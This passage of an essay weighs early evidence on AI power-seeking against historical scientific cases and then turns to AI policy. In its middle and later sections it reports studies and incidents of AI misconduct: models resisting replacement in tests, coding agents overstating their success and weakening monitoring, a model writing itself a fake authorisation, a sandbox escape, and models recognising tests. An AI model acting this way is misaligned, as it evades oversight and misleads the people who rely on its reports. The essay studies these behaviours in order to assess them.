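6. Have other people checked the instrument?

### Where the questions fail

Someone who asked whether the early evidence measured the quantity in dispute would have discounted Koch's tube and the pilot study before CAST. But they would also have discounted Waagstein's seven patients, whose improvement supported the right conclusion. The satellites did measure the quantity the models predicted, and their readings were wrong.

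Halley Bay is a difficult case for the question about regimes. The standard ozone models described air at 30° north, so a modeller could have correctly said that an Antarctic record was outside their range and dismissed it. That would have meant ignoring the most important measurement in the field. People were already using those models to make estimates for the whole world, so data from anywhere should have counted against them.

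Asking what the rival theory predicts is probably the most useful test. It would have shown that Koch's nearly unchanged reading, Solow's estimate of 0.4, and the 68 deaths instead of 71 in the cholestyramine trial could hardly favour either side. But people can only compare theories they have thought of. The CAST pilot would have looked the same whether the drugs were saving lives or killing people, and few cardiologists seriously considered that the drugs might kill.

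Even when each part of a theory has independent support, the theory may be missing a part. Chemists had measured the ozone reactions one by one in laboratories, but the models still failed because they left out a reaction that mattered. In the LDL case, the same patients had a faulty gene, high LDL and early heart attacks, which is much closer to a test of the whole chain.

Friedman and Phelps deserve credit for explaining why inflation would keep rising when most of the rise was still to come. But the competitive model of wages also had a record of successful predictions, since studies of teenagers in the 1970s usually found the job losses it implied. And Arrhenius's prediction wasn't tested directly for most of a century, so a theory may lack a record only because it hasn't been tested yet.

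Outside checks exposed the errors in the satellite record, and researchers could check the Halley readings against a second instrument. But checks can be wrong too, as the South Pole's ozone readings and the weather balloons' temperatures were.

### How often each side is wrong

Historians write about Ångström because he was wrong. Few people remember a sceptic who correctly doubted a bad theory after one crude experiment, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often either side wins. Anyone who already knows who won can also choose questions that neatly separate the winners from the losers.

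*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap in AI testing, called circular analysis. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement in a test scenario and keep adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Some of the drop would probably have happened even if the threat had no effect, because they had tuned the scenario's other details to produce misbehaviour with the threat present.

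Evidence from medicine partly avoids this problem, because reviewers have counted outcomes for whole groups of studies without selecting them by which side proved right. In *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited studies that had reported an effective treatment. Later studies contradicted 7 of them and found weaker effects for another 7, while 20 held up and 11 remained largely unchallenged. So 41% of the 34 properly checked studies were wrong or exaggerated. The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine* gives the example of a 1991 finding that women on hormone therapy had 44% less coronary disease, which later trials did not confirm.

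Early findings can also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* looked at 256 first reports of disease associations that later pooled analyses confirmed. Of these reports, 150 (59%) had overstated the effect by more than half.

A newer count is more encouraging. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) found that 20 of the 24 studies with a suitable replication held up, but another 65 had none. The original effects were not systematically too large. Most of the sample were randomised trials in one leading journal, so the results provide little evidence about less rigorous early findings.

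Theories do no better. Doctors' established practices usually have a plausible mechanism behind them, though often some earlier data as well. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of one leading journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. The rate was much lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals against 495 trials of established practices. Researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, so neither figure is the failure rate of medical practices in general.

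New drugs are a harsher test of theories about mechanisms. Each drug enters human trials with a theory of how it works and usually with encouraging results in animals. Only about 10% win approval, according to Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, put the failure rate for the 2010s at 91% and attribute about 77% of failures to biology, such as toxicity or lack of effect. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments or firms that develop alternatives, but their estimate of the overall failure rate is close to others. These figures imply that of every 100 drugs entering trials, about 70 fail for biological reasons and 9 succeed.

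These samples also test two of the six questions on cases that nobody picked to fit them. Randomisation rules out many rival explanations, for example that healthier people choose the treatment. In Ioannidis's sample, 9 of the 39 randomised trials later proved wrong or exaggerated, compared with 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies. Independent confirmation helps too. Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported their mechanism.

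Researchers discovered most of that genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so hindsight might have made it look more predictive than it was. But in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found that for inherited single-gene diseases, the advantage also held when they used genetic evidence to predict later successes. Even with the full advantage, roughly three in four drugs with genetic support would still fail.

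None of these rates transfers directly to AI. A drug has to do something specific and do it safely, whereas the power-seeking theory predicts that something will go wrong, so it's unclear which side the drug figures favour. A pessimist could fairly say that a training method meant to make AI safe is also an intervention with a plausible mechanism, and that most of those fail. The rates are a better reason to distrust great confidence on either side than to favour one of them.

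### Allowing for a flawed argument

Someone can accept every step of an argument and still think it may contain a mistake that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Here $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to physicists' assurances that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

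The formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument about AI implies an 80% chance of catastrophe and has a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if the argument is unsound. The overall risk is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 42.5\%$. The table changes one input at a time.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it isn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
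| 80% | 50% | 5% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.1% | 40.05% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 55% |

In the first row, raising or lowering the chance that the argument is sound by ten percentage points moves the answer by 7.5 points. The same change in either of the other inputs moves it by 5. So two people who agree about what the argument implies can reach answers of 20% and 72.5% solely because they trust it to different degrees.

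Refuting an argument affects only the chance that it is sound. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives good reasons to think that the leading defences of the strong version of instrumental convergence are less likely to be sound. A reader who accepted all of those reasons would still need to estimate the risk if the defences fail. That estimate would not be zero, because AI could cause a catastrophe in a way the arguments don't describe.

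Reassuring arguments need the same treatment. Suppose someone argues from the good behaviour of present models that the risk is only 0.1%, and the argument has an 80% chance of being sound. If the risk is 20% when the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 4%, forty times what the argument implies.

Ord and colleagues recommend looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model that applies it to the problem, and the calculations. Ångström's theory of absorption was sound, but he applied it to a poor model of the atmosphere. The satellite record contained a correction with the wrong sign, which was closer to a calculation error. Such errors are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were flawed.

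For power-seeking, most of the doubt is about whether trained systems resemble the agents in the theory. Someone might be 90% sure that power is useful for most goals, 99% sure of the mathematics, and 56% sure of the resemblance. Multiplying these gives about 50% confidence in the whole argument. Better proofs could hardly raise that figure, but evidence about how training shapes goals could raise it much more.

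A second argument for the same conclusion also helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound, there is only a 25% chance that both are flawed. The arguments for AI catastrophe are not fully independent, because most of them depend on the premise that AI systems will end up with goals that differ from ours.

### Scoring the evidence about AI

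The next table applies the six questions to the two main kinds of early evidence about AI. For the questions about theories, good behaviour counts as support for the view that training produces lasting good conduct, and misbehaviour counts as support for the power-seeking theory.

| Question | Good behaviour in ordinary use | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantity? | Weak: most records cover helpfulness, honesty and harm to users | Fairly strong for resisting shutdown or taking extra access, weak when graders score only what a model writes |
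| Same regime? | Strong on realism, weak on opportunity, since models have little power to gain | Weak: the situations are mostly invented, and control of anything important is never really available |
| Would the rival predict it? | Weak against the late version of the theory, fairly strong against the early one | Weak where role-play, confusion or conflicting instructions would give the same result |
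| Parts confirmed? | Partly: models understand intentions well, but nobody has shown that they share them | Partly: power is useful for many goals, but nobody knows how often training produces dangerous ones |
| Predicted in advance? | Partly: Steinhardt expected fairly sensible behaviour in 2022, without a precise measure | Partly: Omohundro expected self-protection in 2008, without rates or dates |
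| Instrument checked? | Weak: companies do most of the measuring, on data that outsiders can't see | Fairly strong: outsiders re-run tests and sometimes overturn the original reading |

The record of ordinary use is good but not perfect. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of public sessions and weakened monitoring about as often. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects reports of deployed systems doing things that researchers had documented mainly in experiments. In one report, Claude wrote itself a fake instruction that authorised a deployment. The study treats such cases as proof that the behaviour can occur outside a laboratory, but they can't show how common it is.

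Incident counts depend heavily on who publishes the incidents. The evaluation group METR lists 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and believes most of them happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21, and OpenAI supplied three. The split probably reflects how much each company discloses, more than how its models behave.

Tests give researchers much more control, but also more freedom to find what they are looking for. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis argues that a finding is less likely to be true when studies are small, designs are flexible and many teams are chasing a result. Research on AI misbehaviour often has flexible designs. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour when they first built a scenario, and had to modify it until some appeared. Anthropic gives a similar warning about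 the rates from its audits, because it was searching for interesting failures. It suggests asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

*Propensity Inference* also contains the best attempt so far to test the power-seeking theory against its rivals. The researchers independently varied 12 features of 11 invented workplaces and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six features should matter to an agent that weighs consequences, such as whether the AI is about to be replaced and whether breaking the rules would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained the misbehaviour about equally well, and the first six did not clearly matter more for more capable models.

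Whether the misconduct would work made only a small difference to models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive misbehaviour, and that the more dramatic parts of the story matter more. They add that they often conveyed whether the misconduct would work only subtly, while they described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a much larger effect when a forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish a task. A model may be sensitive to whether it can complete its assignment, even if it does not plan much further ahead.

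More capable models responded more strongly to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, but this has a partly innocent explanation. In the scenario with the largest effect, recent Claude models failed to send an email their user had asked for, often because they stopped to ask for clarification.

Models may also misbehave because they are confused, not because they are scheming. *AM-Bench* (2026) graded whether a model's written reasoning showed that it understood its situation and justified what it did. Some models, including GPT-5.5, misbehaved more often with partial reasoning than with full reasoning. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 44.9% with partial reasoning and 9.7% with full reasoning. A model may understand more than it writes down, but results like these fit poorly with careful scheming.

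*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested another expectation, that power-seeking grows as training rewards a model for reaching goals. The test used sixteen saved versions of one small open model. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and another AI judged whether the answers expressed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate of such reasoning was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after training on preferences between answers. During training on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, it peaked at 46% and then fell to 12%.

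A researcher who looked only at the peak would have reported that such training encourages power-seeking, while one who looked only at the end would have reported the opposite. The study is a good argument for following a model through training, but it is weaker evidence about the theory, because the judge graded words rather than actions and the rewarded tasks gave little reason to seek power. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end.

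Like Waagstein's seven patients, the tests support only a limited conclusion. They are good evidence that present training does not rule out harmful choices, but they provide little evidence about whether a very capable system would seek control. The record of ordinary use resembles the small cholesterol trials, at least for the strong and late versions, because those versions and their rivals predict nearly the same record.

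With the illustrative likelihood ratios from earlier, 0.61 for good behaviour and 2 for misbehaviour in tests, the two kinds of evidence nearly cancel, together raising a belief of 20% to only 23%. This calculation treats them as independent, which is doubtful because the same models and training methods produce both. On these numbers, most of the disagreement about AI risk comes from how much people trusted the theoretical argument before seeing this evidence.

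### Models that learn from their tests

AI models may recognise a test and act differently, and developers use test results to decide how to train them next. Neither complication arises in physics experiments such as Koch's. Carbon dioxide absorbed the same way whether or not he was measuring it, and nobody changed the gas in response to his results.

The closest counterpart to a model recognising a test comes from animal psychology. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his foot but was responding to his trainer, who unknowingly breathed out when the horse should stop. The Lucas critique describes something similar in economics, but economists don't retrain workers after every survey, whereas developers can retrain a model after every test.

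Retraining can make a test less informative even if the model never detects the test. If a safe model passes an audit 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. But the developer might retrain the model until a version passes. If ten versions are all unsafe and pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Ten safe versions would almost certainly include a pass, so the ratio falls to about 1.5.

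Real developers also fix the causes of failures, which makes a pass stronger evidence. But an outsider can't tell whether a version passed because of a real fix or by luck without knowing how many versions the developer tried and whether it trained the model on the test.

Published tests can also end up in models' training data. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the most capable models behaved slightly differently when the instructions asked them to reason inside a "scratchpad" tag, which many well-known alignment tests use. The effect was small, but it supports researchers' suspicion that models have learned to associate the tag with tests.

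Developers can limit these problems by keeping some tests secret and never training on them. They can also study models doing real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* points out that this avoids the problem of models recognising an artificial test. But real work remains a fair check only if developers don't train models to satisfy the automatic graders that score it.

### Findings that would tell the theories apart

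People can read the same result in opposite ways. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of a new model that finds many unknown security holes. One camp sees capability running ahead of control, so its estimate of the risk goes up. Another camp sees a warning that will make governments act, so its estimate goes down. The essay concludes that more data may never bring such camps together. That seems too pessimistic if both sides say beforehand how probable they think a particular finding is. Several possible findings would be worth predicting in this way:

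- Researchers change only whether breaking a rule would help, and confirm that the model has understood the difference. An agent that calculates should break the rule mainly when it helps. A model that is acting out a familiar story should break it about as often either way.
- Developers gradually give the same model wider access and less supervision in real work. If it behaves well now because it lacks opportunities, it should overstep more often as they increase. If training has given it stable habits, the rate should stay about the same.
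- Researchers remove stories about rebellious machines from the training text, then train small models to pursue very different goals. Instrumental convergence implies that capable ones will still discover the same useful means, such as avoiding shutdown. If models are mostly imitating what they have read, this behaviour should largely disappear.
- Testers compare a model's results on tests its developer trained on with results on new tests of the same behaviour. A real change in the model's tendencies should improve both, whereas a narrow fix should improve mainly the familiar tests.

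Gradually widening an AI's access comes closest to testing the late version of the theory, although even a long series of such steps would stop well short of giving it real control. Suppose a believer in the theory gives a 60% chance to a clear rise in overstepping and a sceptic gives it 10%. Someone who thinks the theory is 20% likely and accepts both figures should raise that to 60% if the rise appears and lower it to 10% if it doesn't.

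## Acting before the evidence is in

Someone who thinks the power-seeking theory is 20% likely to be true still has to decide what to do about it. People insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. Whether a harm is worth preventing depends on how bad it would be and how hard it is to prevent, as well as how likely it is.

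### A rule for acting

The simplest rule is to act when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

$$p \times H \times s > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the harm, $H$ is its size, $s$ is the share of it that acting would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of acting. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is, and a law that costs 5 units would prevent half of that harm. The law's expected benefit is $0.2 \times 100 \times 0.5 = 10$ units, which is more than its cost, so it is worth passing.

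The same law is worth passing at any probability above 10%, so someone who puts the danger at 15% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support it. They would disagree about a law that cost 20.

People often argue about $p$ when they disagree about $s$. If a law pushed AI development towards less careful companies or countries, $s$ could be negative, and even a very high probability of harm would not justify the law.

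### The value of waiting

The rule compares acting with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn more. Suppose a study will show in two years whether the danger is real. The government can pass the law now, or wait and pass it only if the study confirms the danger. If it passes a repealable law now and the study finds no danger, repealing the law saves 4 of the 5 units of cost.

The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice. In the last column, if the danger is real, there is a 60% chance that it will be too late to prevent any harm by the time the study ends.

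| Choice | Harm can still be prevented after the study | 60% chance that it will be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | 5 | 5 |
| Pass a law now that can be repealed | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Wait for the study | 9 | 3.6 |

Waiting is worth $0.2 \times (50 - 5) = 9$ if there is no risk of being too late, because the government passes the law only if it is needed. Irreversible harm cuts that to 3.6, which favours acting early. Irreversible regulation favours waiting, because a government that acts early may be stuck with a useless law. In this example, passing a permanent law now is better than waiting only if the chance of being too late is above about 44%. For a law that the government can repeal, the threshold is about 9%.

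Waiting for a test also has no value unless the result could change the decision. Gradually widening an AI's access might be an informative test, raising belief in the theory from 20% to 60% or lowering it to 10%. But this law would still break even at 10%, so waiting for the test would be worth 5 on average, the same as passing a permanent law today. It would be worth less if there were any risk of acting too late.

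### Can anyone supply the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a usable estimate of the probability $p$ of human extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. There is also no reliable model for calculating the probability. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

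A forecaster's track record can't settle the matter either, because someone who treats one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

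They also object that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The claim that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast about something unprecedented. One reader replied that uncertainty about the risk makes it just as hard to be confident in that forecast. Leaving AI unrestricted is also a choice with consequences, and declining to estimate $p$ does not avoid that choice.

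Their criticism is strongest when $H$ is enormous. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, the rule can justify any expense on the strength of a tiny, invented probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason to believe in God. A more modest use of the rule is to calculate the break-even probability for a particular policy and ask whether the risk could plausibly be lower. If the policy is cheap, people who disagree about $p$ may still agree on the answer. If it is expensive, some estimates may be above the break-even probability and others below it, so the rule won't settle the argument.

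Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much is unknown. He shows that an estimate of 25% could come from 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or from 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Policymakers should treat these differently. In the second case, research could change the estimate a great deal, so it is worth funding, and perhaps worth waiting for if the danger is not close.

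### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations.

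The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, but the evidence for risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They judged that systems at the time were not capable enough to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways.

A 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how quickly evidence can go out of date. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI.

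The essay's author is much more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but sympathises with their reluctance to base policy on speculation. Science, like a court, excludes some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use, which makes it slow. Scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus on Arrhenius's speculative argument about carbon dioxide. But the author thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. The author still warns that strict standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, and hopes scientists can reach a consensus much faster this time.

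Arrhenius's case was less urgent than this comparison suggests. He expected carbon dioxide to take many centuries to double, so by his own estimate, waiting for better evidence would have done very little harm. A forecast of dangerous AI within a few years leaves much less time to gather it.

Strict standards of evidence are also less of an obstacle to acting early if they apply only to what scientists call established. A court can order someone to stop an activity while it hears a case, on much weaker proof than a criminal conviction requires. Similarly, a government could take a cheap, temporary precaution against a risk that scientists still regard as speculative.

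### Regulation that produces evidence

Calls for stronger evidence have already influenced legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He and several members of Congress opposed it because it addressed future risks that nobody had observed, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors took the more moderate position that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". In 2025, he and a larger group, which included Narayanan, added that policy should help generate the evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.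 They also recommend studying "if-then" plans, which specify in advance how a government will respond to a particular finding. People who disagree about whether or when the finding will appear can still agree on the plan.

Casper and colleagues worry that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies exaggerated scientific doubt. They add that the evidence about AI is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

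Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. The researchers accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now.

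"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In its February 2025 tally, the European Union had fully met nine of them and the United States only one. Several goals require developers to document risks. Without such a requirement, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

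Process rules usually cost less than bans and are easier to repeal, and they can shorten the time before a government knows enough to choose a stronger policy. But evidence about current models does not necessarily apply to future ones. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Cotra and Piper want researchers to spend less time proving that current AIs are safe and more time working out how to tell whether future ones are dangerous.

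The history of tobacco is a weaker argument for early regulation than it seems, because people tend to forget precautions against harms that would never have happened. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The two groups want many of the same things, including incident reports, disclosure and more outside testing. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor even helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much evidence governments should have before they restrict AI itself.

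### A shelved model and an expected threshold

AI companies face the same choice between acting early and waiting. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

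OpenAI could rely on test results here because it was deciding whether to release the model it had tested, so it did not need to predict what a far more capable system would do. Holding the model back was also reversible, since the company could fix the problems and release a later version. Under these conditions, even imperfect tests can justify a delay.

Theory still helps explain why the results were worrying. The weak version of the power-seeking theory predicts roughly this behavior, in which an agent tries harder to finish its task and oversteps its authority along the way. But a careless model might do the same, so the results are only modest evidence for the theory, even though they were a good reason not to release the model.

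OpenAI had acted on less complete evidence the month before. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The escape had already happened, but OpenAI had not yet confirmed that the model was that capable.

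Anthropic relied much more on a forecast. Its safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. In November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

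There is a good argument for letting expectations count. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that waits for clear proof may have little time to prepare before much more capable models arrive. In the last column of the table, which covers this situation, waiting for the study is the worst choice.

Anthropic's decision was partly empirical, because a company can measure the rate of progress. But to forecast from that rate, the company has to assume that the trend will continue or accelerate, and outsiders can't check that expectation by re-running a test. A company could also use optimistic expectations to dismiss a bad result. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to check by publishing a specific forecast and later comparing it with what happened.

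The threshold is about the speed of AI progress, so meeting it is no evidence that AI systems will seek power. But if Anthropic's forecast is right, researchers will have less time to test that theory before much more capable systems exist.
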